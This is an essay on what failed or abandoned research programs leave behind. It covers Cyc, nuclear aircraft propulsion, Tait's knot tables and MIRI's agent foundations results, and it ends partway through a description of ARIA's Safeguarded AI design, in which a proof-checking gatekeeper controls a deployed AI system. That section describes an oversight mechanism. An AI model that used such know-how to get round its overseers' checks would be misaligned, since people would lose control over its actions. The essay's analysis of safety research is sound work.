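In the early 1980s, companies were building expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow subject. Outside that subject they made absurd mistakes. A medical program, for example, might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford, thought these programs lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply it. His staff would write facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia by hand, in formal logic. Once Cyc had enough of these facts, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading, and eventually by running experiments. Around 1990, Lenat expected Cyc to be learning rapidly from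 text by about 1995.

The staff entered knowledge as short statements called assertions. "John gave Mary a book" becomes, roughly:

- Event1 is a giving.
- The giver in Event1 is John.
- The receiver in Event1 is Mary.
- The thing given in Event1 is Book1.

Because the event has its own name, someone can later add that it happened in August or in a library without redefining "give". Other assertions are general rules, and many of these hold only by default. For example, a more specific rule about penguins overrides the rule that birds fly. Cyc also groups assertions into contexts called microtheories, so that "Socrates is alive" can be true in one and false in another. A missing rule could lead to odd conclusions. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue is still a statue after it melts, because it had a rule that bronze stays bronze but no rule about the shape of statues.

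*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an estimate that the project produced about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The take-off in learning never happened. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a company, Lucid, that was selling applications of Cyc. One of them helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and explained each choice. That is useful, but it is a small part of what Lenat set out to do.

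Few people outside Lenat's company, Cycorp, have built on Cyc. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop of more than 50 researchers who still want a resource like the one Lenat had in mind. They say that restrictions on Cyc's intellectual property made it hard for a community to grow around it. They also say that many of the tasks Lenat wanted Cyc for, such as translation and speech understanding, have seen great progress, much of it through neural networks and large databases of facts about named entities. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp and suggests that this may be because the system is closed.

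From 2001 to 2017 Cycorp gave away a small part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc, but it had few users. So secrecy was probably not the whole problem, though the free part may have been too small to be worth learning.

The best exception is Northwestern University's Qualitative Reasoning Group, which has used Cyc's contents in almost all its projects for decades. It kept Cyc's ontology, the categories that organize the assertions, but replaced the reasoning software with its own, which is better at analogies. The group gives away *NextKB*, a cleaned-up knowledge base that combines OpenCyc's categories with dictionaries and material on space and vision.

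Some of Cyc's ideas and people had influence too. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, says that Cyc inspired SUMO, another general system of categories. R. V. Guha, who had worked with Lenat, later helped develop RDF, a standard way of stating facts on the web as three-part statements. The blog post *Doug Lenat (1950-2023)* is by someone outside the Cyc project who worked with RDF without knowing about this connection.

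Cyc's defenders think "failure" is the wrong word. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calls Cyc neither a success nor a failure, and points out that very few AI companies last 40 years. He quotes Ken Forbus of the Northwestern group, who credits Cyc with first demonstrating that symbolic representations can capture significant portions of common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that language models produce plausible answers that may be wrong, whereas a system like Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each piece of knowledge. They propose combining the two.

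Marcus's example of a language model's mistakes came from Google's Bard in 2023, and models have improved enormously since then. The point about checking the reasoning holds up better, and Chaudhri and colleagues still want knowledge that people can inspect and verify. This is a reason to build something like Cyc, but it doesn't show that anyone should start from Cyc's own 30 million assertions. Marcus says Cyc's biggest problem, from an academic point of view, was that it was proprietary.

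### Aircraft nuclear propulsion

From 1946 to 1961 the United States tried to build a nuclear-powered military aircraft that could stay in the air almost indefinitely. GAO's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* puts the cost at about $1.04 billion, or more than $10 billion in today's money. At the end the main contractors had over 7,000 people working on the program. They had run jet engines on the ground with heat from a reactor, but nobody had built a prototype aircraft.

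General Electric and Pratt & Whitney developed competing engines. In General Electric's, air was heated by passing directly through the reactor and then drove the jet. In Pratt & Whitney's, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to a second loop of liquid metal, which heated the air inside the engine. The Pentagon kept changing its mind about whether it wanted research or a weapon, and it never chose between the engines. In March 1961 President Kennedy recommended stopping both. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect and that the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion.

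The Atomic Energy Commission, which had paid for almost half the program, said that the work on radiation shielding and high-temperature materials was "undoubtedly of great value" to the space effort, and that nobody could calculate how much time and money it had saved. The commission had a reason to defend its own spending, and its claim can't be checked without a number. But it did back the claim with about $20 million in its 1962 budget for new research on such materials and on high-performance reactors, using some of the old staff and equipment.

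The program's best-known byproduct is the molten-salt reactor. Oak Ridge National Laboratory first designed a small aircraft reactor with solid fuel. *The Aircraft Reactor Experiment positive temperature coefficient of reactivity* (Touran, 2025) explains why the lab changed the design. Fission produces xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons and so slows the chain reaction. At the temperatures an aircraft needed, xenon would absorb fewer neutrons as it got hotter, so the reaction would speed up and heat the reactor further. The engineers therefore dissolved the fuel in a molten fluoride salt. The salt expands as it heats, which thins out the fuel and slows the reaction by more than the xenon speeds it up.

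The reactor ran in 1954. According to *Aircraft Reactor Experiment*, the fuel left the core at about 1,500°F (815°C), and the engineers kept the run short because they did not yet fully understand how the salt corroded metal. MacPherson's personal history, *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (1985), says that the aim shifted to civilian power in 1956 and that a second test reactor ran successfully from 1965 to 1969. The commission later dropped the idea. Chinese researchers started a small experimental reactor of this type in 2023, but nobody sells electricity from one yet.

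The aircraft requirement seems to have caused the switch to molten salt, since the xenon problem came from the high temperatures and power densities flight demanded. But the work had moved to a new goal five years before the cancellation, so this case is weak evidence about what people salvage from a program after it fails. The byproduct is also another unfinished program, so a funder can count it as a chance of something valuable, but not as the power plants its supporters hope to build.

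### Vortex atoms and Tait's knots

In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are tiny vortices in the aether, a fluid that physicists then thought filled all of space. The stability of smoke rings made by his friend Peter Guthrie Tait had impressed him. In a frictionless fluid, a vortex would last forever and a knotted one could never come untied, so each kind of knot might be a different chemical element. *Vortex theory of the atom* counts about 60 papers on the idea by about 25 scientists. nLab's *On Vortex Atoms* reports that Thomson had given it up by 1890.

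If elements were knots, someone had to list the knots, and Tait took on the job. A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string. Two drawings show the same knot if one can turn into the other without anybody cutting the string. Tait sorted knots by their crossing number, which is the smallest number of places where the string passes over itself in any flat drawing. A plain ring has none. There is one knot with three crossings, one with four, two with five, three with six and seven with seven. (This treats mirror images as the same knot, and leaves out strings with two smaller knots tied one after the other.)

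Elwes (2008) says in *Noting knots* that Tait had tabulated knots with up to seven crossings on his own by 1877. Thomas Kirkman and C. N. Little then extended the tables. *Kelvin's Vortex Theory of the Atom* says that Tait worked on the list for ten years, by which time it covered knots with up to ten crossings.

The same theory led Thomson to suggest that a sodium atom might be two linked rings, because sodium's light has two bright lines. That suggestion has no scientific value without the aether, but the knot tables are as accurate as they were, because whether two knots are the same has nothing to do with atoms.

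*Knot Theory's Odd Origins* traces the modern study of knots to this attempt to explain matter. Elsewhere Silver calls it an oversimplification, "but not a grave one", to say that Thomson and Tait were responsible for the field, which produced thousands of papers in a recent ten-year period. However, Johann Listing had written about knots in 1847, and the mathematicians who developed topology around 1900 would probably have needed to classify knots anyway. With some evenings of work and a few journal pages, Tait perhaps brought the subject forward by twenty or thirty years.

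### What makes a result stranded

Economists call an asset specific if it loses much of its value in its next-best use. Any business can use a delivery van, but a mould for one car's door handle is nearly worthless to anyone who doesn't make that car. If V₁ is the asset's value in its planned use and V₂ is its value in the next-best one, then

specificity = 1 − V₂/V₁.

An asset that is worth just as much elsewhere scores 0, and one that is worth nothing elsewhere scores 1.

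V₁ is hard to set for a research result. Thomson and Tait wanted a theory of all matter, and if V₁ were the value of such a theory, any piece of mathematics would count as a near-total loss. It makes more sense to set V₁ at what the result cost to produce. A stranded result is then one that has lost its planned use and has a specificity close to 1. If a program spends $10 million on a result that is worth $500,000 to outside users, the specificity is 0.95 and the result is stranded. If outside users value the result at more than it cost, as they surely do with Tait's tables, the specificity is negative.

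Cyc's knowledge base looks bad by this measure. It cost nearly $7 per assertion. If it were worth $10 million in total to outsiders, its specificity would also be 0.95. Cycorp's paying customers should count as outsiders, and they may push the value well above $10 million, but it would have to reach $200 million to match what the knowledge base cost.

A change of plans can leave a program's assets unused before the program fails. GAO found that the aircraft program had never used, or hardly used, about $17.1 million of facilities for their intended purposes because its plans had changed. These included a $6.3 million laboratory in Connecticut for testing radiators. A funder should therefore ask what would still be useful if the plans changed, as well as if the program ended.

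### Five features of results that outsiders use

These cases suggest five features that make a result more likely to find outside users.

1. It answers a question that other people also ask. Power companies want reactors too, but only the armed forces wanted one that could fly.
2. It doesn't depend on the program's central assumption. The two rings of sodium did, and the knot tables did not.
3. It is in a language that other fields read. Oak Ridge measured temperatures and corrosion, which mean the same thing to any reactor engineer.
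4. The researchers published it. Most of Cyc stayed inside the company.
5. Outsiders can check it. Little's tables listed one ten-crossing knot twice, and in 1974 Kenneth Perko showed that the two drawings were of the same knot. Mathematicians could rely on the rest because people were able to find mistakes like that one.

The table scores two results on these features, with 1 for yes, ½ for partly and 0 for no.

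| Feature | Tait's knot tables | Cyc's knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question others ask | 1: mathematicians also want to tell knots apart | 1: many AI researchers want machines with common sense |
| Doesn't need the central assumption | 1: true with or without an aether | ½: the facts hold, but hand-written logic mostly suits people who share Lenat's approach |
| In a language other fields read | 1: drawings of loops | 0: a logic of Cyc's own |
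| Published | 1: in journals | ½: a small part, for 16 years |
| Outsiders can check it | 1: though proofs that two knots differ came later | ½: only the released part |
| Total | 5 | 2½ |

Language gets a zero because knowledge written in one formalism generally can't be used in another, according to Chaudhri and colleagues. This is a problem even though Cyc's logic has plenty in common with other logics. When Northwestern University's Qualitative Reasoning Group began translating its knowledge base into OWL, a common standard, it released 4 of roughly 690 microtheories, and even those left out any relation among more than two things.

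The total is only a rough guide, because one bad score can outweigh the rest. A result that nobody outside the program can see will have no outside users, however well it scores on the other four features. A good score can also mislead. Other researchers shared Lenat's question, which is partly why they found another answer to it, by training neural networks on text.

### Testing the features on new cases

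The larger problem is that these features come from cases whose outcomes were already known. Suppose someone lists 20 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with reuse, each as likely to be present as absent in any result. Each feature has a one in four chance of being present in Tait's tables and absent from Cyc, so about five of the 20 would appear to explain the difference in reuse by luck.

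Computability theory has all five features, but it doesn't test them, because everyone already knew how it had turned out. Some of the other cases fit less well. Bryan Taylor's plots of the standard map reached other researchers without formal publication. AZT had a published formula that any chemist could check, but it went unused for about twenty years. Formal publication may matter less than letting people see the work, and a long time can pass before anyone asks the question that a result answers.

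A fair test, like a comparison with ordinary grants, needs a full list of programs, such as every large program in an agency's 1985 budget. For each program that missed its goal, one group of raters would choose a main result and score it using only documents from the year the program closed. These raters could not know what happened afterward, so famous cases would have to be excluded. A second group, without seeing the scores, would count the result's outside users over the next twenty years. The researchers would set the cutoff between high and low scores before anyone compared the scores with the user counts.

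If outsiders reused 60% of high-scoring results and 20% of low-scoring ones, a test with only about 25 programs in each group would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same list would provide a first estimate of the base rate. Until someone runs this test, a funder can use the five features to decide what to ask about a result, but has no basis for converting a score of 4 out of 5 into a probability of reuse.

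## What mathematical alignment agendas have left behind

Agent foundations has the longest record of any alignment agenda. It is mathematical and philosophical research on what an agent is and how an ideal agent reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced most of this research but stopped supporting it in 2024. A funder can therefore ask the same questions about it as about Hilbert's program or Cyc.

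### What MIRI wanted and why it stopped

The usual theory of rational choice describes an agent that stands outside the world it acts on. The agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and its hypotheses include a true description of the world. A real AI system would be part of the world and much smaller than it, and would have to deal with other systems that were trying to predict it. MIRI wanted a theory that covers this case. Its researchers thought that without one, nobody could design a very capable system and be confident about what it would do, especially once it began to improve itself or build successors.

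According to MIRI's history, its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They turned to alignment around 2003, after Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence does not bring better morals. Agent foundations became the main focus in 2013. Progress was hard to forecast. MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* recalls that for 2016 the staff had expected significant progress on learning human values and on tolerating errors, and little on how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. Instead, they made significant progress on trust and little on the other two problems.

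In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new set of projects that involved more engineering, and kept most of the results private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, said these projects had "largely failed". MIRI kept supporting its older work on agent foundations on a smaller scale, though people sometimes take the failure of the newer projects as the end of that work. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priority, because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and governments had become more willing to listen.

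MIRI and the Agent Foundations team parted in June 2024. In the discussion of that month's newsletter (MIRI, 2024), a staff member explains that the leadership did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought it was good that the research existed. That August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding. A network called AFFINE applied for funding for several former MIRI members but received only small sums. Vanessa Kosoy, whom MIRI used to support, runs a separate mathematical agenda based on learning theory.

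Nobody has proved that the goal of agent foundations is impossible. The organization that funded the research lost hope and turned to other work, and this kind of failure is the most likely to leave behind results that nobody builds on.

### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then changing a single comment would end the cooperation. It could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

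A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other choosing first. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Write □P for "the formal system has a proof of P". Löb's theorem states that if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P. The proof uses the same kind of self-reference as Gödel's:

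1. Gödel's coding gives a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P.
2. If the system proves L, it proves □L → P. It can also check its own proof of L, so it proves □L, and the two together give P. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
3. Suppose that the system also proves □P → P. Combining this with the previous step, it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system proves L. It therefore proves □L, and with step 3 it proves P.

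Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. From the two programs' code, the system can prove that A is true exactly when □B is, and that B is true exactly when □A is. If there were a proof of "A and B", there would be a proof of each, and both programs would cooperate. So the system proves

□(A and B) → (A and B).

When two FairBots play each other, Löb's theorem implies that their proof system can prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates too, even if different people wrote the two programs in different styles. As long as the system proves only true statements, no opponent can trick a FairBot into cooperating while the opponent defects.

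MIRI researchers and their collaborators published this result in 2014 for programs with unlimited search time. Andrew Critch later proved that programs with limited time also cooperate if their limits are large enough. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced his paper about a year late.

One test of whether later work uses an earlier result or only cites it in passing is whether the later work would still hold up without that result. In 2019 the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld published another way for programs to cooperate robustly. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. The simulations end because one of the simulated programs eventually cooperates without running another simulation. This solves the problem FairBot was designed to solve, without using Löb's theorem.

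*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from a team at Google, cites both the 2014 result and Critch's among earlier methods that let agents read each other's code, then offers a method that doesn't require this. These are passing citations, since the paper's own argument doesn't depend on either result. Some of the other papers that cite FairBot may rely on it more, but a funder would have to read them to find out.

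### Logical induction

You might reasonably say there is a 10% chance that the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this. The digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms has to give the statement a probability of 0 or 1. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors at MIRI proposed a solution based on a market in mathematical statements. It has four parts:

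- Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability.
- Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.
- A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell at each day's prices. It has to run reasonably fast, and a tiny change in price can make only a tiny change in its orders.
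- A trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each way of calling statements true or false that fits the proofs so far. The trader exploits the market if its losses can never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains have no limit.

A logical inductor is a computable method of setting prices that no trader can exploit.

Suppose a fast program can list infinitely many theorems, and the market keeps pricing them at 60 cents until their proofs arrive. A trader can spend $6 on ten shares, wait for the proofs, collect $10 and start again. It never risks more than $6 and its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the market. In a logical inductor, the prices of these theorems must therefore approach $1 before anyone proves them. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at 10 cents for digits too remote to calculate.

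Garrabrant's group also showed how to build such a market. Their method gives every possible trader a limited budget and combines all the traders' orders. Because the orders change smoothly with prices, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that each day there are prices at which the combined traders make essentially no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. The calculation is far too slow to run in practice, and the guarantee concerns only the long run.

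The best case of reuse is a 2023 theory of decision-making by Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It adapts logical induction from judging statements to making choices, and would look very different without it. Demski worked at MIRI at the time, so the reuse came only partly from outside. The question that logical induction addresses matters to many philosophers and logicians, and some may have built on the answer in papers that an AI funder would not normally read.

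### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

*Reflective Oracles* (2015), a paper from MIRI and its collaborators, addresses a problem that FairBot avoids. If programs could always work out what other programs will do, someone could write a program that predicts its own output and then does the opposite.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program asks whether the probability that machine M outputs 1 is greater than a number p, and M may consult the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

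Suppose M queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5. This equals the threshold, so the oracle is allowed to answer randomly and there is no paradox. The 2015 paper proves that a single oracle can follow these rules for every machine. Some machines run forever and output nothing, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes how the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1.

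This construction helped settle a question that had been open in game theory since 1993. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that when players repeatedly play the same game and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof requires each player's initial beliefs to give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do.

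A little algebra shows why even a tiny grain is enough. Let λ(h) be the true probability of a history h, let ρ(h) be the probability the player gave it, and let w be the player's initial weight on the truth. The player's forecast is an average that includes the truth with weight w, so

ρ(h) ≥ wλ(h).

We can measure a forecaster's surprise at a history as −log₂ of the probability it gave that history. The player's surprise can exceed that of someone who knew the truth by at most log₂(1/w). If w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess never exceeds 100 bits, however long the history, so the player's forecasts have to become good.

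It is hard to find a set of strategies that keeps this condition true for every player. Suppose Alice thinks Bob could be using any strategy that a computer program can carry out. Her best reply depends on an average over all those programs, including ones that never finish, and no program can calculate it exactly. If Bob reasons the same way, neither player's strategy is among those the other considers possible. The players need a large set of strategies that also includes the best replies to beliefs about that set. Game theorists found only small sets of this kind and proved several impossibility results, as *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

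With a reflective oracle, the set can consist of every strategy that a program can carry out by consulting the oracle. Alice's and Bob's best replies to their beliefs about that set are then also in the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used this to claim a solution. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2016 paper, write that its formulation and proof of a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version were not fully correct, and they supply a solution. They also prove that a program can approximate the strategies ever more closely, though it can't compute how close its approximation is.

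The Google paper builds on this work. It starts from AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues want agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. This makes the grain-of-truth problem harder, because each agent's hypotheses have to include worlds that contain the agent itself.

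Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem in two ways. One uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own forecasts, but it limits how often a program can consult the oracle, and agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The other uses reflective oracles directly, which removes both limits and lets agents with different starting beliefs share one oracle. However, its forecasts depend arbitrarily on how the oracle treats machines that never finish. They describe this part of their paper as a minimal extension of the earlier results and call reflective oracles "a landmark mathematical construction". The paper makes real use of reflective oracles, since the second solution would not work without them.

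It is also outside use, since Google paid for the work and its subject is how agents learn alongside one another. But the ideas passed from MIRI to Google through people who knew one another. Hutter co-wrote both 2025 papers. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had been Hutter's doctoral student. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the 2016 and 2025 grain-of-truth papers, helped invent reflective oracles and used to work at MIRI.

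MIRI's program deserves much of the credit for this byproduct, because reflective oracles came from its own question about how agents can reason about one another. Any funder of game theory could have offered money for a solution to the grain-of-truth problem after 1993, but 22 years passed before anyone produced the tool that solved it. Without MIRI's program, it might well have taken another ten. The value of having the solution that much sooner is still modest for anyone outside a small group of theorists.

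### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel whose mathematics impressed Shimi, assumes instead that the world is too big for any of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly true. In its 2020 update, MIRI named the theory one of its two most interesting pieces of public work that year.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent judges a plan by its expected value under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan. Suppose you know only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to you in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The worst case for leaving it is a 0.6 chance of rain, which gives an expected value of 10 × 0.4 = 4, so you take the umbrella.

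Economists have used this rule since the 1980s. Kosoy and Appel wanted an agent that keeps learning while it uses the rule. In an endless string of digits, for example, every second digit might be 0 while the rest follow a pattern too complicated for the agent. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses all describe the whole string may never settle on a good one. An infra-Bayesian agent can adopt the hypothesis "every second digit is 0, and the others could be anything", and use the half it can predict.

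Learning causes a difficulty, because the worst case can change as evidence arrives. An agent that simply updates every distribution in the set may abandon a plan that it had good reason to choose. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by keeping two things for each distribution. One is m, the part of the distribution that fits what the agent has seen, without scaling it back up to a total of 1. The other is b, the value that the agent had expected from events that did not happen. It then chooses the plan with the largest value of

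min (m's expected value for the plan + b),

where the minimum is over all the pairs (m, b). Because b keeps a record of the possibilities that have dropped out, the original plan still looks best after the evidence comes in.

The theory first appeared in a series of long forum posts that used their own vocabulary. Since 2024, Kosoy and Appel have also written papers on it in the standard terms of learning theory, which aims to limit how much an agent loses while it learns. These papers are extensions of the agenda by its own researchers. They should make it easier for outsiders to use, but it is too early to judge whether outsiders will.

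### How the four results score

The table scores the five features of reusable results as 1 for yes and ½ for partly. I take the central assumption of agent foundations to be that advanced AI systems will resemble ideal reasoners.

| Feature | Löb cooperation | Logical induction | Reflective oracles | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question others ask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't need the central assumption | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
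| In a language other fields read | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Published | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outsiders can check it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4½ | 5 | 4½ |
| Clearest later use | Critch's version for limited programs | A theory of choice, with one MIRI author | Google's theory of embedded agents | Kosoy and Appel's own papers |

Löb cooperation loses half a point on the second feature because it is useful only for agents that can read one another's code and prove things about it. It loses another half point on language because few game theorists know provability logic.

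Reflective oracles score highest, but the scores were not blind, since Google's use of them was already known. It is more telling that all four totals are high. Published mathematics nearly always gets full marks for being public and checkable, so the features can distinguish it from Cyc's private database but do little to distinguish one theorem from another. Reflective oracles stand out because they solve a problem that another field had already written down and failed to solve. A funder could ask researchers in a mathematical agenda to name such a problem at the start.

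### Research that nobody can see

The private projects of 2017 to 2020 would score 0 for publication and 0 for checking, however good the mathematics was. In its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), MIRI told supporters that it would keep new results undisclosed by default. The discussion under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) reproduces much of the reasoning. Ideas about how to align a reasoning system might also help someone build a more powerful one, and finding out which ideas are dangerous can take years. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding whole areas for that reason. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, and MIRI also thought that early work goes better without an audience.

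Readers pointed out some of the drawbacks at the time. One reader was about to start a dissertation on related problems and expected to duplicate insights MIRI already had. Another noted that the people who would make later breakthroughs were probably still students, who learn a field by reading what its researchers publish.

The larger drawback appeared when the projects failed. Soares wrote that he did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Outsiders are even less able to tell, since they can't examine the attempt. By contrast, von Neumann could find the error in Ackermann's consistency proof because Ackermann had published his procedure. Someone who wants to build alignable AI without gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, now has to start almost from scratch and may repeat MIRI's mistakes.

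In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk". The employee thought a later research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". They also thought that people overestimate how much MIRI's secrecy explains its thin public accounts of its work.

Secrecy explains only part of the difference between the two programs. They were also different kinds of research, and the people who saw the private results lost faith in them. But secrecy is the easiest cause of stranding for a funder to address. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, when the private projects were its largest focus, and $4.38 million of its income that year came from Open Philanthropy. A funder of that size can ask for a plan for what happens if the project closes. For example, the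 researchers could publish a technical account after two years unless a reviewer both sides trust finds a specific danger in it. If they refuse, the funder should count trained people as the only byproduct.

### Does it help with alignment?

In a 2026 comment, one of the earliest contributors to agent foundations, whom the paper on Löb cooperation cites for its main result, sees little connection between the field and the AI systems that companies are now developing. The commenter calls the field "only" an extremely fun part of mathematics and philosophy, and leaves it to others to decide whether it deserves money. This is credible partly because the commenter loves the subject and has every reason to claim more for it. On this view, agent foundations should compete for money with other mathematics under Weinberg's criteria, and reflective oracles would count as a respectable contribution.

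The comment was a reply to Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in a 2026 essay that alignment needs new scientific concepts. He thinks most of the field has stopped looking for them. He also credits MIRI with a plan that failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents rather than to spend large sums on systems nobody understood. Another reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any such theory has to rest on absurd simplifications. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, or about mathematical thought before Turing.

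That reply shows that a simple theory of a complicated subject is possible. It is little evidence of how likely one is, because Newton and Turing are famous for having succeeded. Ngo's stronger argument is that a few mathematicians who find nothing would waste only a few salaries and would not make AI more dangerous. He admits that he still has to explain why new concepts would help alignment more than they help people build powerful AI.

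David Manheim's 2023 defense of mathematical safety research relies less on a great discovery. He argues that many problems now studied in machine learning safety first came up in theoretical work, though he allows that the links may be more conceptual than direct. His argument about resources matters more for a grant. He thought that practical safety research was not short of money, and that people good at this kind of mathematics would often not be good at experiments with neural networks. If he is right, the best alternative use of their time is worth little, so even modest byproducts would be worth more. The argument works better for people's time than for money, which a funder can always spend on someone else.

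Manheim also argued that timelines might be long enough for foundational work to pay off. MIRI's leaders gave up on such work largely because they expected timelines to be too short. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away. The first version of reflective oracles took ten years to reach Google's theorists, a year longer than that estimate.

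Kosoy thinks that MIRI discredited a sound direction by retreating from it, because many people concluded when the pioneer declared defeat that any research of this kind was hopeless. She blames particular failings at MIRI, including an echo chamber and a reluctance to learn from existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. MIRI used to pay her, and she now leads a rival agenda that follows her own advice, so she has reasons both to go easy on MIRI and to criticize it. But the record supports her main point, since the result that spread most widely was connected to an established theory, Hutter's, and to an established problem in economics. The decision by MIRI's leaders to stop is evidence about their own hopes, and a funder shouldn't mistake it for proof that the mathematics leads nowhere.

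Kosoy also wants experiments that test the theorists' predictions, and the Google paper suggests where to begin. Meulemans and colleagues think their ideal agents are a good model for current AI systems because both predict actions and observations together. In their theory, an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy of itself can cooperate, since its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do. Researchers could check whether a language model cooperates more often with a copy of itself than with an unrelated model. They would have to rule out that the model is just repeating the many human discussions of this problem in its training data. If the effect remained, agent foundations would have a connection to current AI systems that its early contributor does not see.

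## What alignment programs built on tools and experiments have left behind

Agent foundations research cost little beyond salaries. Programs that train and test neural networks also need engineers and a lot of computing, so their byproducts have to be worth more to justify the expense. But these programs often leave behind software that people can use even if they don't care about alignment. The British government's Safeguarded AI program changed its goal partway through. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after less than a year. The researchers who hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely are now divided, and some have adopted a more modest goal.

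### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research in Britain, committed £59 million over four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The program's first director, David Dalrymple, thought that testing could never give enough confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers try a finite number of prompts and users will think of others. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed that such a system should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks a proof about what the system will do. The design has five steps:

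1. People and AI models together write a mathematical model of the part of the world where the system will work, such as a power grid. People review every change to it.
2. They write a specification of what counts as safe. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. Engineers train a neural network to do the job, and favor networks whose behavior is easy to prove things about.
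4. Another AI model searches for a proof that the network meets the specification from every starting condition that the world model allows.
5. A small, simple program checks the proof. Only a network that passes goes into use.

People have to trust the world model but not the AI that finds the proof, since a faulty proof fails the check. If the model leaves out something important about the grid, even a valid proof doesn't guarantee how the real grid will behave.

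The proof can take the form of a short certificate. Suppose that a controller manages a warehouse's stock of a medicine. Each day the stock rises by one pallet with probability 0.6 or falls by one with probability 0.4, and running out counts as harm. Give a stock of x pallets the danger score

D(x) = (2/3)ˣ.

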